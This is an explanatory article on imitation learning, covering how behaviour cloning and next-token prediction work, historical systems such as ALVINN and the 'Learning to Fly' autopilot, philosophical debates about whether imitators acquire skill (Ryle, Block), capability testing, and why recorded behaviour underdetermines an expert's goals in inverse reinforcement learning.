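# What an AI system learns from recorded human demonstrations: the skill behind them or only the recorded behaviour

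## How AI systems are trained on recorded behaviour

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system learns a behaviour from records of someone performing it. Engineers have used it to steer vans, fly simulated aircraft, move robot arms and play video games, and language models begin their training in the same way, with written text as the record. The record shows what a person did but leaves out most of what the person knew, noticed or was aiming at. Researchers have therefore asked since the earliest experiments what the trained system has learned. It might have learned a stock of recorded sequences, a rule that matches what the person does in similar circumstances, or an ability that carries over to new circumstances, perhaps even the person's ability to go on learning.

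### The basic terms

Suppose a laboratory wants a robot arm to pick up a cup. An operator moves the arm by remote control, and ten times a second a computer records the camera image and joint angles, along with the command the operator has just sent. Picking up the cup takes twenty seconds, so the file contains 200 entries. Each entry pairs a situation (technical papers usually write "state" or "observation") with an action. The ordered sequence of entries is called a trajectory, and the number of steps in it, here 200, is called the horizon, written H. Any such recording of someone doing a task is called a demonstration.

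Researchers call the operator the expert, whether or not the operator is skilled. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, let the expert behave in any way, good or bad. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey of the field, also use the term for groups of people and for computer programs. The learner is the system that engineers train on the recordings.

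A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each situation. One line of a policy might be "With the gripper three centimetres left of the handle, move right with probability 0.9 and down with probability 0.1." A complete policy covers every situation the arm could meet, including those that occur in no recording. Imitation learning is an attempt to get from trajectories, which are finite lists, to a policy, which is a function.

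The list also leaves out part of the event. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics that works through a similar cup task, point out that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain. An operator who remembers filling the cup will lift it more carefully, but the file does not record that memory.

### Behaviour cloning

The simplest and most widely used method, behaviour cloning, treats imitation as a prediction problem. For the cup, engineers might collect fifty trajectories, which gives them 10,000 pairs of situation and action. They take a neural network, a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. For each recorded situation the network produces a probability for every available action, and a training program compares those probabilities with the action the expert took. The usual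 measure of error is the logarithmic loss:

L(π) = − Σ log π(a | s)

Here π is the policy, π(a | s) is the probability it gives to the expert's action a in situation s, and the sum runs over every recorded pair. A pair adds about 0.11 to the loss if the policy gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if the probability is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. The training program shifts the weights slightly to lower the total, and repeats this many thousands of times. Once the loss stops falling, the engineers freeze the weights and connect the network to the arm, where it takes in images and outputs commands.

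Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the policy with the lowest loss is the one that makes the recorded actions, taken together, most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. A trajectory's probability also depends on how the cup and the arm respond to each command, but that factor is the same for every policy, so behaviour cloning needs no model of the physics.

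The loss also works when an expert doesn't always act the same way in the same situation. Each recording contains the action chosen but not the probability of choosing it. Even so, if operators in the same situation pass an obstacle on the left in 70% of recordings and on the right in 30%, the average loss is lowest when the policy assigns a probability of exactly 0.7 to left and 0.3 to right.

The formula doesn't measure whether the policy lifts the cup. A policy can have a low loss because it predicts the operator's commands closely, yet still fail in the last centimetre of the movement. One that reliably lifts the cup by another route has a high loss. The sum also covers only situations that the expert reached. In use, the policy's own actions determine which situations it meets next, and small errors can build up.

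### Text as behaviour

A language model learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its training task is next-token prediction: given the text so far, assign a probability to each possible next token. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, set out why this is a special case of behaviour cloning. The situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. The world's response to an action is trivial, since the new token simply joins the end of the text. The loss has the same form as before:

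L(π) = − Σ log π(next token | text so far)

When the recorded behaviour is text, the horizon is the length of the text and the expert is whoever wrote it. A model trained on the web learns from a huge number of people of every skill level, and from much material that nobody would call a demonstration. Vedder notes in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, an essay on the parallels between the two fields, that one standard web collection shrank from 6.1 terabytes to 750 gigabytes after its curators removed repeated passages, cookie notices, placeholders and similar material. Text has one advantage over the robot's file, which is that each situation contains everything written up to that point, whereas a single camera image shows only the present moment.

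In reinforcement learning, the system acts, a program or a person scores the result, and training makes the actions that scored well more likely. *Select and Improve* (2026), a study of how language models learn to reason, compares this objective with that of supervised fine-tuning, which is behaviour cloning on example answers. Supervised fine-tuning raises log π(y | x), the log-probability that the model gives a supplied response y to a supplied prompt x. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the response y itself, and training raises the expected value of a reward R(x, y), which is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. An imitation learner never receives such a score. Foster and colleagues explain that imitation is often attractive for this reason, since showing a robot how to grasp is easy and writing down a reward that captures good grasping can be hard. Imitation also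 avoids a long period of trial and error.

### A van that learned to steer

The best-known early system is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s to steer a converted Chevrolet van. The first version, described in *ALVINN*, learned from 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each labelled with the correct curvature. It then drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wood on the campus. Pomerleau planned to have the network learn from a human driver but had not yet done so.

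The artificial pictures took about six hours to generate, and a network trained only on gentle simulated curves failed at a sharp real one. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau replaced them with camera images taken while a person drove at roughly four miles per hour for about five minutes. The network received each image, reduced to 30 by 32 pixels, as the situation, and the driver's steering direction as the action. It was tiny by later standards, with five units between the 960 inputs and the 30 outputs, which stood for directions from sharp left to sharp right. It then steered the van at up to 20 miles per hour, the vehicle's top speed, including on parts of the road that were not in its training data.

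The network must have learned some kind of rule, because a stored sequence of steering movements would have been useless on those new stretches of road. Its weights indicated that the rule depended on the training roads. The middle units responded to painted lines after training on multi-lane roads and to the road's edges after training on single-lane roads, although nobody had programmed either feature.

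But part of the rule, how to steer the van back to the middle of the road, came from Pomerleau's geometry rather than from the driver. People drive down the middle and so never show how to get back to it. Pomerleau had the computer shift each image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of a quarter of a metre, and calculate the corrected steering direction for each copy.

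### Skills that operators could not describe

Donald Michie, an artificial intelligence researcher at the University of Edinburgh, came to imitation through the problem of automating specialists' work. Programmers would interview a specialist and write the answers down as rules. This failed for fast physical skills because the people who had them could not say what they did. Michie (1993), in *Knowledge, Learning and Machine Intelligence*, called such skills "subarticulate" and proposed to recover them from "behavioural traces", the logs of what a skilled person did at the controls. Michie and Camacho (1994), in *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data*, described the resulting programs, or "clones", as symbolic representations of behaviour below the level of conscious thought.

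Bratko (1997), in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, credits Michie with the phrase "behavioural cloning" and distinguishes two aims behind it. One was to produce a controller that worked, and the other was to produce one that people could read, so that it would explain the operator's skill and perhaps help teach it to others. Because of the second aim, the group mostly used decision trees (nested if-then rules) instead of neural networks.

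Bratko also reports an experiment in which people who had done a task could not describe their method well enough to program it. Eight students learned to control a simulated cart with a pole hinged on top. They had to bring the cart to the middle of its track without letting the pole fall, and they saw only four moving bars on a screen, with no hint of what the bars stood for. Two students who had succeeded at least once then tried to write their method as a program. After about a week, none of their programs could complete the task. Later one of the two gave a learning program two ten-second recordings of his own control, and it produced several controllers that worked.

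The comparison is not quite even, because by then the student knew what the system was, had an animated picture of it and took special care to demonstrate cleanly, and someone had to tune the learning program's settings. More tellingly, one of the successful controllers reversed the direction of its push about five times as often as the student had, and its motion resembled a textbook engineering solution more than the student's own. The program had learned to balance the pole from the recordings, but apparently not in the student's way. Bratko's diagnosis was that the method treats a trajectory as an unordered set of pairs, while a human operator also relies on recent history and on a current goal that exists only in the operator's head.

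### "Learning to Fly"

The programme's most ambitious early test used a flight simulator. Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992), in *Learning to Fly*, modified the simulator to log a pilot's actions and used the logs to build an autopilot. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, describe the design more fully. Three people each flew the same plan thirty times: take off, climb to 2,000 feet, level out, turn right, turn back towards the runway, line up, descend and land. Each flight produced up to 1,000 control actions, about 90,000 recorded events in total. Each event recorded the aircraft's position, angles, speeds and control settings. Because people take time to react, the researchers paired each action with the state of the aircraft a moment earlier.

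The researchers kept the three pilots' data separate because each pilot had a personal style. One might hold altitude with the throttle and another with the elevators, the surfaces that tip the nose up or down. They also divided every flight into seven stages, and for each stage a program called C4.5 built four decision trees, one each for the elevators, rollers, thrust and flaps. One pilot's take-off rule for the elevators had three lines: if the nose is already above a certain angle, hold it level; if the aircraft is not moving, hold it level; otherwise pull back.

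The finished autopilot flew the complete plan from take-off to landing, and flew it very smoothly because C4.5 had pruned away many of the pilot's slips and corrections. Michie's group had seen this "clean-up effect" before, and some clones outperformed their trainers. The trees for rollers and elevators were separate, with no link between them, but they worked together during a sharp turn because the rollers banked the aircraft and the bank triggered the elevator rule.

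The researchers divided the flight into stages, and hand-written code determined when one stage ended and the next began. The learning program therefore never had to learn the order of the stages from the recordings, even though most of the flight's purpose lay in that order. Bain and Sammut add that the clones had no representation of goals and could fail entirely in a situation outside the range of the training data.

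In *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*, Michie gives an example of the same weakness from a version of the pole-and-cart game in which players scored mainly by driving the cart back and forth across the middle of the track. A clone of an expert player stayed near the middle, as the expert had, and balanced the pole more steadily. But the expert's wobbles and corrections had carried the cart across the middle, so the steadier clone rarely crossed it and scored poorly. Michie concluded that learning from skilled performance takes "more than mindless imitation".

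### Where such training is used in 2026

Robotics now relies on demonstrations more than any other field. Many robot policies are vision-language-action models, networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. *LA4VLA* (2026) describes their usual training material as large collections of trajectories, each with images, actions and an instruction that states the goal. These collections are far larger than ALVINN's five minutes of data. Xiaomi (2026), the Chinese electronics company, trained its Xiaomi-Robotics-1 policy on 100,000 hours of recorded manipulation from more than 1,700 settings, collected without tying the data to any one robot's body. A second training stage used a smaller collection that included over 7,200 hours of real robots working in homes. Vedder writes that robot laboratories are still mainly trying to scale up imitation, and that the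 field's remaining problem is making reinforcement learning work for robots.

Language models went through that change earlier. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) outlines the training sequence that frontier models share: next-token prediction on a huge body of text, then supervised fine-tuning on example responses, then training on human preferences or automatically checked answers, usually by reinforcement learning. Only the first two stages are behaviour cloning, and according to Vedder, most training computation now goes into reinforcement learning.

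In practice, developers often alternate the stages. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical training guide, describes how the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was trained. Its developers fine-tuned it on a small set of worked examples, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned it again on the model's own best answers, and finished with more reinforcement learning. *InfiX-V1* (2026) reports a related arrangement in which the fine-tuning examples include synthetic ones, so in both cases a machine produced some of the demonstrations.

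A finished frontier model has been trained to imitate people and other models and to raise a score, so its abilities alone cannot show how much it learned from imitation. Cleaner evidence comes from systems trained only by imitation, or from comparing the same model before and after the later stages of training.

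## What it means to have a skill and not only copies of its results

Pomerleau's van and Bratko's pole-balancing programs clearly learned something from their recordings. It is harder to say what, because several outcomes would count as learning, and a test that detects one may be no evidence of another. School arithmetic is simple enough to show how these outcomes differ.

### Four things a learner might have

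An adult who adds well works through 100 different sums on paper, and a computer records each question with its answer. Each sum adds two numbers from 0 to 99. There are 10,000 such sums, counting 12 + 30 and 30 + 12 separately, so the recording covers one per cent of them. Engineers train a learner on the 100 recorded questions and answers. A tester then gives it other sums from the same range, such as 47 + 38, then sums of three-digit numbers, such as 347 + 285, and finally problems that use an operation not in the recording.

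The learner might only replay, repeating the stored answer whose question most closely resembles the present one. If the recording contains 46 + 38 = 84, it answers 84 to 47 + 38. It gets all 100 recorded questions right and a few others by luck. Only one in every hundred possible sums was recorded, so the nearest recorded sum is usually several units off. A robot that replays finds the stored trajectory whose opening image looks most like the present scene and repeats its movements.

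Or the learner might have a policy that matches the expert in situations like those recorded. It answers nearly all of the 9,900 unrecorded questions as the adult would. But it might add the units, carry if necessary and add the tens while reading only the last two digits of each number. It would then answer 47 + 38 correctly, but for 347 + 285 it would add 47 and 85 and answer 132. A policy that matched the adult perfectly would also match the adult's mistakes, so if the adult forgot to carry in one sum out of twenty, the policy would fail to carry just as often.

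A generative capacity is an ability to behave appropriately in an open range of situations, including kinds that nobody recorded. A learner with this capacity answers 632 to the three-digit question and can also handle numbers with four or forty digits. It may run out of time or memory, but its method does not depend on the range of the recording.

A learning capacity is the ability to improve at a task, or master a new one, through further experience. For example, a learner might see a dozen worked subtractions and then be able to subtract. A pocket calculator can add any numbers that fit on its display, but it has no learning capacity, because no number of examples would teach it an operation it wasn't built to perform. A child who still gets half her sums wrong may have a large learning capacity. Learning capacity is therefore not simply a higher grade of generative capacity, and a test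 for one can fail to detect the other.

The distinction between a matching policy and a generative capacity depends on how the tester sorts situations into kinds. The sum 100 + 1 is close to 99 + 1 if sums are sorted by size, but it belongs to a kind missing from the recording if they are sorted by number of digits. The same difficulty arises in robotics, where replacing a blue cup with a red one may be a trivial change or a new kind of situation, depending on what the policy responds to.

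### The same capacity, or one that does the same work

An adult adds columns from the right and carries tens. A calculator converts the numbers to binary and passes them through logic circuits, and someone with an abacus slides beads. All three have a capacity to add, but it is not the same capacity if that means the same inner process.

Whether a learner has the process that produced the recording is therefore a separate question from whether it has any process that would do the same work. Correct answers to new sums are good evidence that it has some such process, but weak evidence that it has the original one. To find out whether the learner adds the way the adult does, a tester would look at side effects. People slow down when a sum involves carrying, and their answers are sometimes off by exactly ten. A calculator shows neither pattern. Bratko's controller could also balance the pole,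 but apparently not in the way the student did.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues that a different process can still amount to an ability. He imagines Martians who behave just like people. The two species trade, enjoy each other's films and write for each other's journals. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work quite differently, as if two teams of engineers had made different design choices. For example, one design might reason directly with English sentences, while the other first translates them into a logical notation. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent.

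### Ryle on knowing how

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945) that knowing how to do something is different from knowing facts about it. In his example, a clever chess player tells a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick there is. The opponent learns them by heart and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly because he can't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Another maxim about when to use the others would not help, because applying that one also takes skill, and so on without end. On this account, experts "can only show what they know". Programmers later ran into the same obstacle when they interviewed specialists.

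No single performance establishes a skill. This matters for recording performances, which looks like the right way to get at know-how if know-how appears only in performance. In *Concept of Mind*, Ryle describes a soldier who hits the bull's eye. To decide whether it was luck, onlookers need to know whether he can hit it or come close when the wind strengthens, the range changes and the target moves. His other shots and the advice he gives his neighbour are also evidence. If a drunkard makes a brilliant chess move but most of his other moves break the rules, spectators will call it luck.

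A skill is therefore a disposition, a tendency to act in certain ways if certain circumstances arise. A disposition can exist without being exercised, as glass is brittle even if nobody ever strikes it. But brittleness shows itself in only one way, while the exercises of a skill are what Ryle calls "indefinitely heterogeneous". He compares skills with character traits, noting that Jane Austen needed a thousand different situations to convey one heroine's particular kind of pride. Any recording, however long, contains only a finite sample of the open-ended range of ways a skill can be exercised.

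The same answer can come from very different dispositions. One of Ryle's schoolboys answers a multiplication question by rote while thinking about cricket, and another works it out. Their answers would differ only on a question outside the memorised table. A similar test applies to knowledge of facts. Someone may be able to recite the distance from Oxford to Henley but not use it to work out the distance to a village along the way. Ryle says such a person has "museum-possession" of the fact but lacks "workshop-possession".

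Ryle also requires a skilled agent to keep learning from practice, which a calculator cannot do. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark tests each step, drops what fails and repeats what works. In intelligent practice each performance changes the next, and "the agent is still learning." A habit, which comes from drill, only produces copies of earlier performances. By this standard a network with frozen weights has at best an elaborate habit, no matter how many new sums it gets right. That seems too strict as a definition of ability, because it puts a machine that adds any two numbers in the same class as one that recites a list. But it describes human skill well, because in people the ability to handle new cases and the ability to learn from practice normally come together. "The skill behind the recording" can mean either ability.

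*The Concept of Mind* also describes a boy who learns chess without ever hearing the rules. He watches other people's moves and notices which of his own moves they accept or reject. Behaviour cloning supplies only the watching, because during training the learner makes no moves in a game that anyone could accept or reject.

Some philosophers dispute Ryle's separation of know-how from knowledge of facts. Navarro's encyclopedia entry *Knowing how to* (2021) traces the present debate to Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who defended the opposite view in 2001. The dispute is about what kind of knowledge a skilled person has, and it doesn't affect Ryle's practical advice to vary the circumstances and watch what happens.

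### Block's machine

Ryle holds that skill lies in what someone would do in different situations, but Block argues that even perfect behaviour in every possible situation would not be enough for intelligence. Block uses the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart.

Suppose the test lasts an hour. The number of conversations people can type in that time is enormous but finite. A team of programmers lists every conversation in which one party's replies all make sense, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would answer. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. The machine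 can reply sensibly for the full hour, whatever the judge types. Yet Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because one of the programmers thought of any clever pun it makes.

The equivalent in arithmetic is a list of all 10,000 answers, and using it amounts to replaying a complete recording. No question about numbers from 0 to 99 would distinguish the list from a learner that adds. Block uses the Martians and the machine to argue that very different processes can underlie intelligence, but a simple search through a vast memory cannot. Block says that such a search lacks "richness" but admits to being unable to define it.

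Block answers the objection that his machine would be too large by saying that it only has to be logically possible, because his argument is about what intelligence is and not about what anyone could build. He takes an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation uses 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe.

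That reply is philosophically fair but of little use to an engineer, who wants to know about real systems of limited size. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) includes this limit in its definition of intelligence. An agent counts as intelligent if it can respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Shieber later calculated how much information a machine could store and retrieve under the laws of physics. According to his summary, *…“blockhead” argument…* (2015), a machine that had memorised all its answers could pass a Turing test of a few seconds at most.

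However, pure storage becomes impossibly large only where the possible situations multiply. At one byte per answer, the complete table of sums takes up 10,000 bytes, less than a small photograph. A robot that always picks up the same cup from the same spot could work from a few stored trajectories. Even in conversation, Block suggests, a program that combined a moderate number of stored conversations with a set of tricks might do as well as most people. Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program of about two hundred lines, used such tricks. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, it picked out the word "father" and printed a stock question about fathers. A mixture of storage and tricks is physically possible, so a tester has to check whether a trained network uses one.

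Another objection is that a table can't answer anything it doesn't contain. The list of 10,000 answers has no entry for 347 + 285, and Block's machine has nothing to print once the hour is up. Block answers that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a Turing test that lasted five hundred years. But he concedes that, setting aside death, boredom and limited memory, people probably have an unlimited capacity that the machine lacks. This doesn't weaken his argument against the behaviourists, who can't appeal to inner mechanisms to describe that capacity. The concession is useful for imitation learning, though, because more memory lets an adding procedure handle longer sums, while a list gives no new answers until someone adds entries.

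McDermott, in *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test*, objects to the verdict on the machine itself. An automatic procedure could have produced the machine's giant table by optimising a computer model of a mind. Anyone who would credit the model with mental states should then credit the table with them too. In the arithmetic case, someone could run an adding program on all 10,000 questions and save the results. The saved list perhaps deserves some of the credit due to the program, but it still has no answer to 347 + 285.

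### When a model counts as having a capability

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer a definition of capability for use in testing. They begin with Kevin, a man who reliably tells Ming vases from forgeries. He may still lack the ability to detect forgeries, because he may have memorised these vases and their labels, or he may be sorting them by condition if the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. Similarly, a language model that answers 57 to 23 + 34 may not be adding, because the prompt might also have told it to output 57 whatever the question.

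A person or model can also fail at a task despite having the skill. Kevin does badly in poor light without losing his ability, and a language model's score can change with the wording of a prompt although its weights stay the same. The definition therefore lets the tester look for favourable conditions. A model can do a task if there are some background conditions, such as a way of phrasing the prompt, under which its output is reliably correct, across many questions, whenever the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task. The definition uses "directed at" where we would say "trying" for people, so it doesn't require the model to have a will.

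To check whether a model's answer to "What is 23 + 34?" is directed at addition, the tester changes the question in two ways. Replacing 23 with 24 changes the sum, so the output should change. Rewording the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" doesn't change the sum, so the output should stay the same. A model following an instruction to always output 57 fails the first test, and one following an instruction to output a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second. The tester discards the outputs that fail and measures how often the rest are correct.

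A system that replays answers from 100 recorded sums fails this check because it answers 84 to both 46 + 38 and 47 + 38. The complete list of 10,000 answers passes for every question in its range. Harding and Sharadin accept that if Kevin had memorised every Ming vase in existence, it would be fair to say that he could detect forgeries. A model that repeats memorised answers has a specific ability in a setting with no unseen questions, but it lacks the general ability. We therefore can't say whether a model can add until we specify the range of sums.

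Within a stated range, a modest number of questions is enough. Shieber compares the problem to estimating how much of a dartboard is red by throwing darts at random. Suppose a model's true success rate is below one half. The probability that it nevertheless gets more than three quarters of k randomly chosen questions right is less than

e^(−k/16)

That is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. The guarantee covers only the pool the tester drew from, so a thousand random sums of numbers from 0 to 99 give no such assurance about sums of three-digit numbers.

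Harding and Sharadin point out that a behavioural check cannot separate two capabilities that always lead to the same behaviour. A calculator and a careful adult both pass a check on arithmetic, so finding out whether a model has the adult's process may require looking inside the model. The check is also hard to apply to some tasks. In translation, almost any change to the input alters the correct output, so a tester has few irrelevant changes to try. It is also unclear how much a tester must reword a question before it stops resembling a memorised one.

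### Copying actions and reproducing results

Psychologists who study how children and animals learn from others use "imitation" more narrowly than engineers do, to mean copying the actions themselves. They use "emulation" to mean reproducing the result, using any actions that work. For example, a child who watches someone find a total on an abacus and then finds it with pencil and paper is emulating.

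In an experiment published in 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a puzzle box. The demonstrator poked a stick into a hole in the top of the box and then into a hole in the front. The first poke had no effect on the reward, because a barrier inside the box separated it from the top hole. The chimpanzees tended to copy both steps when the box was opaque, but to skip the useless one when the box was transparent and they could see the barrier. The children generally copied both steps with either box.

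The chimpanzees switched from imitation towards emulation once they could see how the box worked. The children had the same view of the box but kept copying. They may not have understood what the barrier did, or they may have thought the extra poke was part of what the adult wanted. Faithful copying is therefore poor evidence of whether the copier understands the task.

Behaviour cloning rewards imitation in the psychologists' sense. A policy that left out the useless poke would have a higher loss than one that included it, even if both got the reward. With the recorded sums, copying the action is the same as copying the result, because the answer is both the only recorded action and the result. The two differ again if the recording includes the adult's working.

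Emulation resembles having a capacity that does the same work as the expert's, but emulation differs from imitation in outward actions, while having the same capacity as the expert depends on inner process. A learner could copy every movement of an expert's hand by a process quite unlike the expert's.

### The argument against capacity

The case for doubting that imitation passes on a skill has three premises:

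1. The recording covers only situations that the expert met.
2. Many different processes would have produced the same recording.
3. Training rewards only agreement with the recording.

It follows that nothing in the training ensures that the learner acquires the expert's process.

The first premise is true of any recording, but it matters only if the learner will meet situations unlike the recorded ones. If the task is narrow enough, or the collection large enough, practically every situation it meets will closely resemble one in the data. An engineer could check this by logging the situations that the finished system meets and measuring how far each is from the nearest recorded one.

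Logic alone supports the second premise, because the 100 recorded sums are compatible with any answers to the other 9,900 questions. A vast number of rules therefore fit the recording, but most of them make no sense, and no real training procedure would find them. If researchers trained many networks of different designs on one recording and all of them behaved alike in new kinds of situation, the premise would be weaker in practice, because the other rules would hardly matter. Even then, the networks might share a process that differs from the expert's.

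The third premise describes the loss function accurately but leaves out the rest of the training. When several rules fit the data equally well, the one a system learns depends on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to generalize from limited data in one way rather than another. Engineers create that bias, often without intending to, when they choose a network's design and the method for updating its weights. The premise would be false of training as a whole if changing the design, while keeping the same recording and loss, reliably turned a learner that failed on three-digit sums into one that succeeded.

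### The argument for capacity

The opposing case starts from what successful prediction demands:

1. Predicting varied new behaviour requires compressing it.
2. The best compression of enough behaviour resembles the process that produced it.
3. Training tends towards such compressions.

If all three hold, a learner with enough varied recordings tends to acquire something like the expert's process.

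The link between prediction and compression is exact. An efficient code spends −log₂ p bits on an event to which a model gave probability p, so an action with a predicted probability of 0.5 costs one bit. Added up over a recording, these costs are the logarithmic loss of behaviour cloning in other units. A full accounting also includes the length of the model:

total length = length of the rule + length of the recording given the rule

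For 100 sums, a list of answers takes 100 bytes. A short program for addition might take about as much, so the rule would save nothing. For all 10,000 sums, the list takes 10,000 bytes and the program is no longer than before. For the million sums of numbers from 0 to 999, the list needs two million bytes, because the larger totals no longer fit into one byte each. The rule saves more as the amount and variety of behaviour grow, which is why the second premise includes the word "enough".

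The reason to believe the first premise is the amount of storage a machine like Block's would need. The premise would be in doubt if a system that stored its examples whole and answered by looking up the closest ones predicted many kinds of new behaviour as well as a compact model did.

The argument depends most on its second premise, which is also the easiest to doubt. For a list of correct sums, the shortest rule on an ordinary computer is the processor's own addition instruction, which works in binary and carries no tens. Compression would then give the learner a capacity to add, but not the adult's. But suppose the adult sometimes drops a carry and writes 75 for 47 + 38. Unlike a rule that only finds correct totals, a rule that represents columns and carries can predict those slips. An expert's errors and hesitations may therefore contain more information about the process than the successes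 do. A model would be evidence against the premise if it predicted the expert closely in many new kinds of situation, slips included, while its internal computation contained no counterpart to the expert's steps.

In support of the third premise, Harding and Sharadin remark that representing more abstract structure helps to compress the surface statistics of a large body of text, such as which words occur together. Training may not find such representations, even though they help. The usual loss does not penalize long rules, and a network with room for every recorded answer can bring its loss close to zero by storing them all. Any pressure towards a compact rule must come from inductive bias, extra penalties that engineers add, or recordings too large for the network to store. The premise would fail if networks kept reaching a low loss on their recordings while doing badly on unrecorded questions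 from the same range, even as the recordings grew.

Both arguments could be sound. The sceptical one says that the learner isn't guaranteed to acquire the expert's process, and the other says that it tends to acquire something similar. A learner that added in binary would not be using the expert's process, but it could still answer 347 + 285. To deny that the learner has any general capacity, the sceptic needs the further premise that the rules training actually finds usually fail on new kinds of question.

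## Why one record fits many different experts

The second premise of the sceptical argument was that many different processes would have produced the same recording. This seemed to matter little for the 100 recorded sums, because most of the alternatives were rules that nobody would use. It matters more if ordinary, competent people could produce identical recordings while wanting different things, responding to different cues or knowing different facts.

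### Inferring what the expert wants

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function (a rule that scores each step) that gives that behaviour the highest total score. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe behaviour cloning as an attempt to learn "how" an expert solves a task, and inverse reinforcement learning as an attempt to learn "why". An engineer who knew why the expert acted that way could let the learner work out new actions when its surroundings changed.

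*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out the problem and names its main difficulty, degeneracy, meaning that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero at every step fits any behaviour, because every policy is then equally good. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains one of the paper's remedies, a penalty that favours reward functions with non-zero values in only a few situations. The penalty narrows the choice, but it doesn't show that the expert's goal was simple.

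### One path and two goals

In a simple example, a floor has two rows of three squares. The expert starts at the bottom left, and the exit is at the bottom right. A wall fills the bottom middle square, and a potted plant stands in the top middle one. The recording shows the expert going up, right, right and down to the exit.

Suppose the expert only wants to leave. Reaching the exit earns 10 points and each move loses 1, so the recorded path scores 10 − 4 = 6, and no other path does better. Now suppose the expert also wants to water the plant, which earns another 5 points on the first visit. The same path scores 11 and is still the best. Every route to the exit passes the plant, so the extra 5 points raise the score of every successful run equally and can't affect any choice. Mistakes wouldn't help distinguish the two goals either, because a needless step back adds two moves whichever goal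 the expert has.

Then someone moves the wall from the bottom middle square to the top right one. The direct way to the exit is now open, and the two goals favour different routes:

| Goal | Past the plant (4 moves) | Straight to the exit (2 moves) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Water the plant and leave | 15 − 4 = 11 | 10 − 2 = 8 |

A single recording on the new floor would tell the two experts apart, which even a thousand more on the original floor could not do. On that new floor, a policy cloned from the original path matches neither expert. It goes up, then right, and then keeps trying to move right against the wall.

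Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define exactly when such ambiguity matters. Let R* be the expert's real reward function and R′ another candidate. Write f(R) for the recordings that an expert with reward function R would leave, and g(R) for what the engineer wants to compute, such as the best path. The recordings are good enough if, for every pair of reward functions,

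f(R′) = f(R*) implies g(R′) = g(R*)

This holds for the two goals in the example if g is the best path on the original floor, but not if g is the best path on the new one. An engineer who will only use the original floor can therefore ignore the ambiguity.

Skalse and colleagues also work out what stays open after unlimited recordings. If the expert always acts optimally, nobody can detect a change to the reward function that leaves the best actions the same. An expert who makes mistakes, but makes costly ones less often, reveals more, because the frequency of each mistake shows how much it costs. Even then, an observer could not detect an added term of the form

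γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This term adds a bonus Φ when the system enters a situation s′ and subtracts it when the system leaves. The factor γ, which is below 1, discounts later rewards. The bonuses cancel, so they don't change which actions are best.

Moving a wall changes how the world responds to an action. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function can fit the old recordings perfectly and still take almost any value where those responses differ. Their proof covers reward functions that can depend on where each step leads, but not some simpler kinds. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this kind of analysis to cases where engineers already know something about the goal or the algorithm's inductive bias, and finds the results largely unchanged. Recordings from several environments can reduce the ambiguity, as the single recording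 on the new floor did.

### Separating goals from errors

Moving the wall distinguished the two goals only because both experts were good at getting what they wanted. Someone who still walks past the plant after the wall has moved may want to water it, or may only want to leave and be taking the old route out of habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put this problem in a general form. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy π. The planner contains all the person's good sense, biases and mistakes:

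p(R) = π

An observer who knows a person's policy π completely still can't recover their reward function R, because any proposed R fits π when paired with a planner that ignores R and outputs π. Watching the person on more floors doesn't help, because another such planner outputs whatever the person does there too. An assistant that acted on a goal inferred this way could do at least half as badly as the worst possible case.

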